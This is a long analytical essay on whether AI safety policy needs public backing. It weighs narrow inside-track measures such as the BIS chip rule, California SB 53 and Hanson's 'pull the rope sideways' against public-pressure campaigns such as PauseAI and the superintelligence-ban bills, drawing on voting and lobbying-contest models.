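# Does AI safety policy need popular support?

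## What popular support means and what AI safety policy asks for

AI safety policy covers laws, regulations, technical standards and international agreements meant to stop advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or acting outside its developers' control. Most proposals concern frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

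People who work on AI safety policy disagree about whether they need public support. One camp favours narrow measures, meaning specific, technical changes that affect few actors and that officials can adopt without a broad public campaign. The economist Robin Hanson calls this "pulling the policy rope sideways". Another camp holds that only public pressure moves governments when a rich industry objects. A third thinks mass campaigning makes the resulting policy worse. Two American measures show why the need for public support may depend on the policy being sought.

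On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that controls exports, published a rule about renting computing power. The United States already restricted the export of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but it was less clear whether those companies could rent time on the same chips in a third country. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) that a supplier now needs a licence to ship such chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide computing above a set threshold to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The cost falls on chip designers, cloud providers and data centre operators. The rule took effect on the day it was published, and the public had sixty days to comment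 afterwards. In its press release, BIS (2026) credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Another law firm, WilmerHale, takes this as a sign in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that departments had split over whether to issue the rule. The rule needed the agreement of officials, and no legislator voted on it.

California's Senate Bill 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Every covered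 developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. To become law, the bill needed majorities in two chambers and the governor's signature. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the last Senate vote as 29 to 8. A year earlier, the governor had vetoed a stricter version, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

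California's legislators answer to voters and hear from the companies they propose to regulate, while the officials who wrote the chip rule don't face election. The law therefore seems to be the measure that needs public backing, but that can mean at least four things, and a politician has reason to fear only some of them.

### Agreement, salience, votes and organisation

Most polls measure agreement, the share of people who say yes when an interviewer describes a policy. Respondents give up nothing by saying yes, and many may not have thought about the subject before the interviewer raised it.

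Salience is how important an issue is to voters compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. The political scientist Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out the difference with a standard model of voting. In its simplest form, a voter's opinion of a politician is

U = a + B × Σ bⱼ |Sⱼ − Qⱼ|

where Sⱼ is what the voter wants on issue j, Qⱼ is where the politician stands, and B is negative, so that distance lowers the voter's opinion. The weights bⱼ add up to 1 across all issues. A poll on AI regulation measures S. Salience is b.

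Voters can favour a policy and still re-elect a politician who opposes it, as an invented example shows. A state senator votes against a bill that would make AI companies pay for outside safety tests before they release a model. In a poll, 80% of voters in her district favour the bill, as does her challenger at the next election. On a scale from 0 to 10, the senator's position on AI is 10 points from what the 80% want, while the challenger agrees with them exactly. On the cost of living, the senator agrees with them exactly and the challenger is 1 point away. The candidates do not differ on anything else. If a typical supporter of the bill gives AI a weight of 0.02 and the cost of living a weight of 0.5, the senator loses 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the challenger loses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the voter re-elects the senator. The voter would choose the challenger only if AI's weight were above 0.05. The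 calculation also assumes that voters know how the senator voted on the bill. The companies that would have paid for the tests will know, but most voters will not unless somebody tells them.

Salience is harder to measure than to define. Pollsters usually ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (quoted in Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011, *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*). Wlezien objects that the answers mix an issue's importance with how badly things are going. On his account, a voter names the issue with the highest product of importance and dissatisfaction, so an issue can drop off the list because the government has handled it well or because a recession has pushed it down. In Gallup answers from 1973 to 2000, he found that mentions of the economy rose when leading economic indicators worsened. Asking for only one problem also leaves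 out whatever comes second in people's minds. Yeager and colleagues found that a new version of the question brought out more concern about global warming and the environment than the old one. A low rank for AI is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, and a jump after an accident need not mean that people's priorities have changed permanently.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome. They want campaigns to raise AI's rank to create what they call "policy demand". Several of them work for organisations that run or advise such campaigns, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

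Being willing to vote on an issue goes further than calling it important. Leeper and Robison (2020), in *More Important, but for What Exactly*, note that earlier studies found mixed support for the idea that people vote on the issues they call important, and the paper's subtitle refers to the "insignificant role" of stated importance in vote decisions. This is a reason to be careful with results like the NBC exit poll of November 2026, in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The question combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose for purely local reasons, and voters who said the issue weighed heavily might have chosen the same candidate anyway.

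An organised constituency is a group of people who will reward or punish politicians over one issue and who have the members, money, and staff to read bills and track how politicians vote. It can be small and need not have the majority on its side. Industry already has such organisations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill in committee and then asked the governor to veto it. He signed the bill, so organisation does not guarantee a result, but it does ensure that politicians hear the objection at every stage.

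### Who must consent, and who pays

AI safety proposals differ widely in how many people can block them and in how much they cost those who have to comply.

| Kind of measure | Who must consent | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agency rule under existing law | The agency, the White House, other departments with a stake | Companies in the regulated trade and their customers abroad |
| Public funding and voluntary technical standards | Legislators who write the budget; the standards body; companies that choose to comply | Taxpayers, thinly; companies that adopt the standard |
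| Disclosure law | The legislature, and the governor or president | A few frontier developers, mostly in staff time and lost secrecy |
| Licensing or liability | The same, plus a regulator or courts able to enforce it | Developers, through delayed releases or damages; possibly their customers |
| Pause or treaty | Congress and the president, two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty, and rival governments | Developers, investors, chip makers, and everyone who would have used the systems |

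Agency rules look easy to make because Congress has already given the harder consent by passing the law behind them. BIS draws its main powers over chips from the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of a defence bill. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which restricted chip sales to China, stated that the act exempted the agency from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments first. But an agency can do only what the old statute allows, and officials sometimes stretch it. BIS had once advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority. In November 2026 it acted without the bill. WilmerHale's lawyers point out this sequence, which gives opponents an argument that the agency has exceeded its powers.

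Funding and standards provoke less resistance because no particular group bears much of the burden. Standards can also gain force later. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, so a company may have to account for how it uses a technical committee's voluntary document, even though no legislator voted on its contents.

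Disclosure laws require companies to reveal what they do but not to change it. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, which kept the extra burden small. Even so, a disclosure bill can need the consent of people who have no formal vote on it. A similar Utah bill cleared a House committee without dissent in 2026. Utah's constitution gives the White House no vote, but Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader there that it was "categorically opposed".

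Under SB 53, a developer may publish its risk assessment when it releases the model, and no state official has to approve the release. A licensing regime would let a regulator refuse the release. Liability would leave the decision to the company and make it pay for the harm. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for liability rules and for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

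A pause would stop the training of more capable models, either for a fixed period or until developers could show that continuing was safe. If one country paused alone, developers elsewhere could carry on, so most campaigners for a pause want a global one. That would need the agreement of foreign governments, which American voters don't control, and it would threaten the revenue of an entire industry.

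### Quiet routes and public ones

Advocates can seek any of these measures in two ways. An inside strategy means persuading officials and experts directly, through briefings, draft text, research and people who take government jobs. An outside strategy means putting public pressure on them, through protests, advertising, petitions and threats to vote against them. Many groups do both. *Artificial intelligence models*, an official California Legislature analysis of SB 53, lists three advocacy organisations as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Sponsoring a bill in California is mostly inside work, even when the sponsors also seek public support.

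The inside strategy suits the ways US policy can change without a public fight: agency rules, executive orders and clauses in must-pass bills. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress but cannot create new law by itself. Members of Congress who dislike a clause in a must-pass bill, such as the yearly defence authorisation, or have never read it, still vote for the bill. In November 2026, supporters of tighter chip controls were trying to attach language from four separate bills to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027.

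Opponents of regulation can use the same routes. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Earlier that year, a budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but senators removed it by 99 to 1 once they had to vote on it separately.

The moratorium was an attempt at preemption, a federal rule that stops US states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. The federal rule can be a ceiling, which no state law may exceed, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in place and overrides weaker ones. Congress is now arguing over which to choose. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In November 2026, one of its two authors proposed turning that clause into a floor.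 *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told a panel that companies need one consistent standard across all 50 states. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, said "three years is a lifetime in AI" in response to a proposal for a three-year freeze on state rules.

Whether anyone but Congress can preempt state AI laws is in dispute. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says neither the commission nor the president has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Either way, people who want state safety laws may have to win again in Washington,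 even after California's governor signs one.

Getting a measure adopted is also different from making it durable, which means that it survives a change of government or sustained lobbying. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. By May, under a new president and after protests from industry and allied governments, the agency announced that it would not enforce the rule. The chip rule of November 2026 formally rescinded most of it. Officials made and later removed the Diffusion Rule without a vote.

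The three camps therefore disagree over two questions. The first is whether the lack of popular support hurts AI safety policy, meaning that if more voters had cared, measures that failed would have passed, or measures that passed would have been stronger or lasted longer. The second is for which measures the lack of support does not matter, because the people who must consent to them never have to answer to voters for their decision.

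## The case that narrow measures need no public backing

Robin Hanson's phrase about the policy rope comes from a short 2007 blog post, *Policy Tug-O-War*. The post gives general advice on improving policy and doesn't mention AI, but the advice suits a small group with expertise and few supporters, which is how many AI safety advocates see themselves.

### Hanson's tug-of-war

Hanson starts by imagining every possible policy as a point in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. One dimension is the overall tax rate, and another is the rule for taxing someone whose income varies from year to year. Today's laws are one point in this space, and understanding policy means knowing which moves away from that point would leave people better off.

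Most political debate concerns only a few dimensions, such as abortion, total taxation, and the amount of regulation. Hanson cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who explained 85% of the variation in US congressional votes with a single underlying dimension. He attributes this to how people form coalitions. Allies want proof of loyalty, and taking the expected side on a familiar question provides it. He says many of the neglected dimensions matter a great deal to human welfare, but the only evidence he offers is his own study of many policy topics.

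Each familiar dispute is like a rope with a team at either end. One more person hardly moves the rope, because so many people are already pulling the other way. She also has little reason to think she knows better than all of them which way it should go. If she instead pulls sideways, on a question neither team is fighting over, few people will bother to resist. Few will have thought about that question either, so she is more likely to find an improvement others have missed.

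Hanson's main example is taxation. He advises setting aside whether taxes should be higher or lower and asking what the government should tax, with the overall rate and the share that the rich pay held constant. For example, should it tax leisure as well as work, or tax height or beauty? Should this year's tax bill depend on last year's income?

If total revenue stays the same, any change in what the government taxes will raise somebody's bill. Tall people would have good reason to oppose a tax on height, but they have no association to lobby for them in Washington. A change to the tax treatment of oil wells could also leave total revenue the same, and the oil companies would notice it at once. Few people resist a sideways pull if the losers are scattered or lose very little, but a measure can lie outside the main political conflicts without meeting either condition.

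Hanson admits that this approach has drawbacks. Listeners try to place any proposal on one side of a major policy dispute, and if they can't, they suspect its author of working for the other side. Proposals outside those disputes also struggle to win support and attention. He recommends them only to people who can find a relevant audience and are secure enough to say what they like. A tenured professor has that security, but a campaign group that depends on donors may not.

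Hanson returned to the subject twelve years later in *To Oppose Polarization, Tug Sideways*. A commentator might argue for a larger navy relative to the army without saying whether the military budget should grow. Readers will believe he has no hidden motive only if he has never taken a side on the size of the budget, and it also helps if he doesn't come from a navy family. Partisans may attack him anyway, although Hanson thinks they also hurt themselves when they attack a respected person. Sideways proposals like this one usually appeal to efficiency, which political coalitions rarely want to oppose openly. Yet Hanson seldom hears commentators complain that their efficiency arguments were mistaken for partisan ones, which he takes as a sign that few of them make efficiency arguments.

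The need for a neutral reputation is awkward for AI safety groups. An organisation that has called for a pause will find it hard to appear neutral about the pace of AI development when it proposes a narrower measure, such as a system for tracking chips.

### What one more unit of effort buys

Economists often treat lobbying as a contest in which each side spends effort to raise its chance of winning. In the simplest formula, which Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, links to the work of Gordon Tullock, a side's chance of success is its share of all the effort:

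P = own effort / (own effort + opposing effort)

*Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes a version of the formula with a constant added to the denominator, so there is some chance that nobody wins. The constant can represent inertia, since officials have other work and may never get round to a proposal that nobody opposes. The numbers in this table are hypothetical and only illustrate how the formula behaves.

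| Situation | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Contested issue, 50 units on each side | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| The advocates add one unit | 51 / 101 | 50.5% |
| Their opponents also add one unit | 51 / 102 | 50% |
| Neglected issue, one unit against inertia of 2 | 1 / 3 | 33% |
| An industry then opposes it with 20 units | 1 / 23 | 4% |

On the contested issue, one more unit adds about half a percentage point to the chance of success, and counter-mobilisation can cancel that gain. On the neglected issue, the same unit gives a one-in-three chance. But if an industry enters with 20 units, the chance falls to about 4%, and the advocates would need 11 units to get back to one in three.

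The comparison leaves out how much good each victory would do. A gain of 33 percentage points is about 67 times as large as a gain of half a point, so if opponents don't respond, the neglected issue is the better choice unless winning the contested one would do more than 67 times as much good. Someone who thinks that only a licensing regime or a pause would prevent a catastrophe may well believe that it would. If the industry fights the neglected measure too, the ratio falls to about 9.

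Whether the industry lobbies against a measure depends on how much it stands to lose. Suppose it would lose V units if the measure were adopted, and it chooses its lobbying effort G to minimise the sum of its lobbying spending and its expected loss. With the advocates at one unit and inertia at 2, that sum is V/(3 + G) + G, which is lowest when G = √V − 3. The industry should therefore stay out if it would lose 9 units or less, and spend 20 units if it would lose 529. A duty to publish a document that the company has already written may fall below the threshold, but a rule that can delay the release of a major model probably won't. Hanson's claim that few people will resist thus assumes that no organised group would lose enough to make lobbying worthwhile.

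The half-point figure also depends on the choice of formula. Jia and colleagues describe other contests, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts. In one version, with the sensitivity parameter set to 1, adding a 51st unit of effort against 50 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 73%. One more pull on the main rope would then be well worth making. Jia and colleagues suspect that the ratio formula is popular because it is mathematically convenient. Corchón objects to some difference formulas because the odds change with the unit of measurement, such as cents instead of dollars. Under either formula, an equal response from opponents cancels the gain.

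McMurray (2025), in *The Invisible Hand of Politics*, builds a fuller model of the tug-of-war, and the result is less favorable to Hanson. Opposing efforts cancel in this model too, and people waste a great deal of effort holding policy where it is. But when McMurray extends the model to many issues, people pull on all of them, because working on one issue doesn't make it harder to work on another. They also pull harder the further policy is from what they want. Policy on each issue therefore meets resistance in every direction and settles close to the average of what people want, which leaves few easy improvements.

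Hanson's argument depends on few people paying attention to a measure. That is realistic for voters, who will never hear of most bills, but less so for industry, whose trade group CCIA keeps count of state AI bills. A narrow measure may meet opposition from companies even if voters don't notice it.

### Secret Congress

Hanson wrote mainly for people who comment on policy. In 2021 Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias made a related claim about legislation, the Secret Congress hypothesis. They argued that Congress looks deadlocked because the press covers the bills that divide the parties. Congress also passes important bills with votes from both sides, they said, and can do so because those bills get little attention. They cited Hanson's tug-of-war and presented these bills as evidence that pulling the rope sideways can work.

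Bazelon and Yglesias argue that when a well-known bill passes with support from both parties, voters give the president some of the credit. Members of the other party therefore have a reason to block it even if they like its contents. If voters haven't heard of the bill, helping to pass it doesn't look like giving the president a win, and nobody will face a primary challenge over it. They drew on the political scientist Frances Lee, who found that Congress divides more sharply by party on issues that the president champions.

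The Week's *The Secret Congress paradox* lists some of their examples from 2021: a bill to fund drinking water and wastewater systems, the COVID-19 Hate Crimes Act, and the United States Innovation and Competition Act, which passed the Senate with 68 votes. During the same months, Republicans uniformly opposed better-known bills on voting rights and gun control.

Bazelon and Yglesias accept that loud partisan campaigning can help pass bills if it leads to an electoral landslide. Otherwise they recommend educating congressional staff and giving interested members a "legislative subsidy". Hall and Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* models lobbying as a gift of policy information, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist, not as an attempt to change anyone's mind. An AI safety group that works this way needs at least a few members of Congress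 who already want the measure and lack only the time or expertise to pursue it.

Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* questions whether a lack of press coverage helps bills pass. Bills that nobody objects to may pass easily, and reporters may ignore them because there is no fight to report. In that case, keeping quiet about a controversial bill would not help it pass.

The examples partly support each side. More coverage would probably not have turned half the Senate against the water bill, since money for pipes is popular and Brown Political Review sees little in it to fight over. The COVID-19 Hate Crimes Act is a poor example of secrecy, because attacks on Asian Americans were national news when Congress passed it. The No Surprises Act, which banned surprise medical bills, is the best example for Bazelon and Yglesias. The press had covered the problem widely but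 paid little attention to the bill's progress through Congress. Hospitals and doctors' groups later sued over the act, so it passed even though organised groups stood to lose from it. But publicity about surprise medical bills may also have helped it pass by making them hard for politicians to defend.

Brown Political Review also cites visible measures with support from both parties. The infrastructure act of 2021 passed the Senate with a bipartisan majority after months of coverage. A proposed ban on stock trading by members of Congress attracted supporters from both parties while the public was watching, although supporting a bill is easier for a politician than passing it.

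Visible bills can also fail without dividing the parties. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reports that the Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024, as part of a package, and then failed in the House. Almost every senator supported the bill, so fear of handing the president a win can't explain much of its failure.

Both explanations predict that many quiet bills will pass, so counting those bills won't settle the question. The explanations differ on what would happen if someone publicised such a bill. On Bazelon and Yglesias's account, it would lose votes from the other party. On Brown Political Review's, an uncontroversial bill would pass anyway, and a controversial one would have failed even without publicity. Under either account, an advocate with an uncontroversial measure loses little by staying quiet. Whether to publicise matters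 much more for a measure that an industry opposes, and the examples provide less evidence about that choice.

Some AI provisions have become law with little public notice. The defence authorisation act for 2026 includes rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. *Congress Enacts AI Provisions in Five-Bill Spending Package* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a law that also ended a partial government shutdown and passed the House by 217 votes to 214. With a shutdown at stake, few members can have based their vote on the AI clauses, so those clauses didn't need a bipartisan majority of their own. The defence provisions apply to government agencies, so AI companies have little reason to fight them. That makes these provisions weak evidence that Congress would quietly impose duties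 on the companies themselves.

### Applying the argument to AI

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a movement that has historically worked behind the scenes. An online forum post, *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, gives reasons to continue that way. It argues that officials deal with some risks well, such as biological weapons and asteroid impacts, even though voters don't demand it. Officials have their own reasons to act, including national power, economic stability and a wish to avoid future controversies. Persuading them is also quicker than changing a whole country's opinions, which matters if dangerous systems are only a few years away.

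The author also worries that a public debate could split voters into pro-safety and anti-safety camps, making any party aligned with the anti-safety camp harder to work with. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht likewise wants to keep measures that need precise drafting away from public attention.

The post cites two examples from AI policy, an executive order and the export controls on chips, and voters seemed to have little to do with either. If the order is President Biden's from 2023, President Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. The main chip controls survived, and BIS extended them in November 2026. Officials in both administrations wanted to keep advanced computing power from China, so the controls had a purpose that didn't depend on anyone's views about AI safety.

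Some of the post's other examples work against its conclusion. The author says politicians cooperate on corn subsidies and copyright extensions while the public takes no interest, but farmers and copyright owners have lobbied for those policies because they benefit from them. Pepper Culpepper calls this quiet politics, in which organised business tends to win because most voters aren't paying attention. The author also argues that rules against catastrophic risk would hardly affect people who don't own millions of dollars' worth of computing power. That may keep voters calm, but the companies that do own it can afford to lobby against the rules.

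The author is unsure and concedes that climate activism has arguably succeeded as a popular movement about a largely future risk, and that AI has already become a political issue although safety advocates did little to make it one. If politicians take sides anyway, advocates who avoid the public give up potential supporters and may not keep the issue out of party conflict.

*Nonpartisan AI safety*, another forum post, applies Hanson's advice to research by looking for projects that would appeal both to people who fear that AI could kill everyone and to "accelerationists", who want it to advance quickly. A project's results must be very useful even if AI turns out to be safe, and probably enough to prevent a disaster if it turns out to be dangerous.

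The author's candidates for narrow measures concern three questions about AI and the law: whether a developer can stop a model running on the developer's servers from breaking the law while carrying out a user's instructions, whether it can make the safeguards on an openly released model hard to remove, and whether investigators can find out why an AI broke the law. A commenter adds protecting AI labs against powerful adversaries, which people could support on national security grounds.

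Both camps could reasonably want this work. The post gives much less reason to think the work would be enough to prevent a disaster. Its author also hopes that success would lead to laws requiring the new techniques in all AI models, and some groups would lose out under such laws. Research into safeguards that users can't remove threatens nobody, but a ban on models without them would worry every company that releases its models openly.

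The author suggests rebranding the uncontroversial parts of AI safety research as "AI Lawfulness". This risks the suspicion that Hanson described, because accelerationists who recognise the research agenda may conclude that its supporters are hiding their real aim. Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants advocates to avoid false pretences. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, recommends measures that reduce AI risk and "genuinely" serve another government goal. She gives three examples:

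- Governments that want economic growth could support technologies that defend against AI risks, such as the use of AI to develop vaccines, which could also protect people against pathogens engineered with AI.
- They could improve their ability to monitor AI, as the UK's AI Security Institute does. The same knowledge helps officials to spot useful applications and foreign threats.
- They could prepare for a crisis, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on power or water systems. The preparations would be useful whatever officials think about more extreme risks, and they could reveal early signs of those risks.

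Measures like these give officials a reason to act even if interest in AI safety fades. Whittlestone was writing after the Paris summit of early 2025, where US vice president JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. But the other goal also limits what a measure can do. A government that monitors AI to promote innovation may not want to publish findings that would slow innovation down. Whittlestone doesn't claim such measures are enough. She also recommends building political interest, possibly through the wider public, and preparing stronger proposals for when politicians become more concerned.

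A later forum post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, disputes the value of searching for neglected policy ideas. It argues that good practices for AI safety already exist but nobody enforces them, because most people who shape AI policy don't believe the problem is real. If this is right, a legislative subsidy would have few legislators to help. Advocates might still not need a mass campaign, because the post is concerned with the most influential 100 to 1,000 policymakers, and advocates could approach that many people directly.

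### Conditions for doing without the public

The case for quiet, narrow measures depends on several conditions, and some AI measures meet more of them than others.

1. No organised group would lose more than a fight is worth to it. California's SB 53 came fairly close, because it added little to what the largest developers already did. The chip rule of November 2026 did not, but BIS could issue it anyway because officials had a strong reason to act and a legal power they were willing to use. Organised losers therefore make a quiet measure harder to adopt without always preventing it.

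2. Someone with the power to adopt the measure already wants it, or would want it after a good briefing. Inside work can supply drafts and evidence, but Hall and Deardorff's theory explains help for allies and has little to say about converting opponents.

3. Nobody else is able and willing to block it. The Utah disclosure bill had a committed sponsor but died after the White House objected.

4. The issue stays out of party conflict for as long as the work takes. Advocates control only part of this. An accident, a wave of job losses or a president's speech can make AI a partisan issue even if every safety group stays silent. Even if the NBC exit poll of November 2026 overstates how many votes AI changed, it gives politicians less reason than before to assume that nobody is watching.

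5. Opponents can't undo the measure as quietly as its supporters won it. The AI Diffusion Rule failed this test, because no group of voters knew enough about it to punish anyone for dropping it.

6. Small measures can reduce the risk enough. Hanson's advice helps people to find improvements, and a long series of them could add up to a great deal. But if safety requires developers to give up products that they expect to earn billions from, somebody will have to pull on the main rope, with the industry at the other end.

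## The case that safety policy needs public pressure

In 2023 Holly Elmore argued in detail for using public pressure to advance AI safety policy. Elmore came to AI from animal advocacy and founded the US branch of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a global pause. In her view, advocates had worked from the inside because for years most people dismissed warnings about dangerous AI as science fiction, which left no other option. She argued that ChatGPT changed this in late 2022, but advocates kept working mainly from the inside.

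Elmore points to women's suffrage, Prohibition and the US drinking age of 21 as cases where advocacy changed the law. All three campaigns won, so they don't show how often public campaigns fail, and Prohibition lasted only 13 years. But she makes the modest claim that even a small chance of success would justify the effort, because so much is at stake and so few people were trying.

### What public pressure is supposed to do

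Elmore expects voters to give legislators cover against industry. A politician who backs a strict AI bill risks well-funded opposition at the next election, and support from constituents makes that risk easier to bear. The Congress elected in November 2026 gives an idea of how much cover a strict law would need. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Even if they all voted for the bill, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to defy their own president. They would still risk losing a primary even if a good briefing convinced them that the bill was wise.

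Industry money doesn't always deter candidates from supporting AI safety rules. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology executives and investors, had raised over $100 million and entered nearly 30 races by June 2026. After that month's primaries, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who wanted safety rules as "far from silenced" and said the industry's own spending had made AI more visible to voters. But many factors affect primaries, so these results are only weak evidence that voters were rewarding a position on AI.

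Outside pressure might also make companies accept requests that insiders are already making. Elmore's example was ARC, a nonprofit that tested frontier models for dangerous abilities and had to worry that developers would refuse it access. If the public distrusted developers enough, she argued, the developers would ask for outside tests to clear their names. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* describes an earlier case in which Google yielded to pressure from employees, who staged walkouts, and withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI and drones. But Google needed those employees, and most members of the public have no such leverage over a frontier developer.

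A demand to halt AI development can make a moderate proposal, such as compulsory audits, look reasonable. Britain offered a partial test in September 2026, when an MP introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that could outcompete people and escape their control. The government refused to back the bill but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, as Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. However, the government had also rejected a more moderate proposal, a "kill switch" to turn off a model in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

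Elmore's last worry is that if safety advocates stay quiet, the public will still hear about AI policy, but from the industry and from politicians with other aims. This is a good reason to speak in public, but doing so doesn't require an organised constituency. A group can publish explanations and give interviews without asking anyone to march or change their vote.

### Can legislators supply the details?

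Critics complain that public demands such as "pause AI" are too crude to become good law. Elmore replies that advocates should state the aim and show that people support it, while legislators write the mechanism. Legislatures will debate and amend any proposal, and a complicated demand has more parts that can go wrong in that process. She also thinks a clumsy law could still help. She cites an estimate that US agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete an environmental impact assessment. If the aim is to slow AI down, such a delay is useful whatever the assessment contains, though people usually count it as a drawback of regulation.

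Her reply is less convincing for a ban on superintelligence, because the ban's effect depends almost entirely on its wording. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the British bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the authorities. A developer may not know whether a system meets that definition until it has built the system, which is too late for a ban on development. The bill therefore also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources that could be used to build such a system. Developers can carry on much as before if officials define precursors narrowly, but a broad definition could cover a great deal of ordinary computing.

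Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an American version the same month. It would ban superintelligence and pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, at 10^26.

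Developers can count operations in advance, but the number is only a rough guide to what a system can do. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. A system that needs 4 × 10^25 operations today would need 10^25 in two years, which would put it under the limit. The bill lets the head of the new department adjust the limit every year, so the pause would depend on that official lowering it quickly enough as methods improve.

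During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. Without an exception, this would stop a developer from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous fault. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the opposite complaint that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

Elmore saw one of these problems herself. If a law limits computing power while training methods improve, the first large training run after the limit is lifted could produce a sudden jump in ability. A badly designed pause could therefore cause the danger its supporters want to avoid. Elmore suggested raising the limit in controlled steps, and judged that, on balance, a pause would still gain time.

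Campaigners have helped write bills rather than leaving the mechanism to legislators. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, drafted the British bill and, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, advised on the American one. Companies write drafts too. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes a proposal under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. No other agency could order a developer to stop releasing a model. Elmore's reply justifies a simple slogan, but a campaign still needs people who can draft legislation, because a developer may otherwise supply the wording first.

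### The animal-welfare comparison

Elmore takes her model for combining inside and outside work from animal advocacy. The Humane League asks food companies to treat farm animals better and also protests against them. Direct Action Everywhere goes further and might break into a factory farm at night to rescue animals and film the conditions. The Good Food Institute, which works inside the system, could celebrate the meat producer Tyson's investment in a start-up making meat without slaughter while the Humane League campaigned against Tyson. On this account, food companies agree to reforms more readily when refusing would bring them more trouble. AI safety had plenty of people working inside the system and hardly anyone working outside it.

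Elmore offers little beyond her own experience as evidence that the radical groups helped the moderate ones. A proper test would compare companies that faced both kinds of group with similar companies that faced only moderates. She also credits ballot measures in Massachusetts and California with much of the movement's success. Their passage is evidence that voters will protect farm animals when asked directly, but not that radical groups help moderate ones.

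A British example from Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, fits her argument better. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, and the public disliked it. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab still credits the protests with greatly raising the profile of insulation, after which moderate groups won policy changes. But insulating homes doesn't require a powerful industry to give up its main product.

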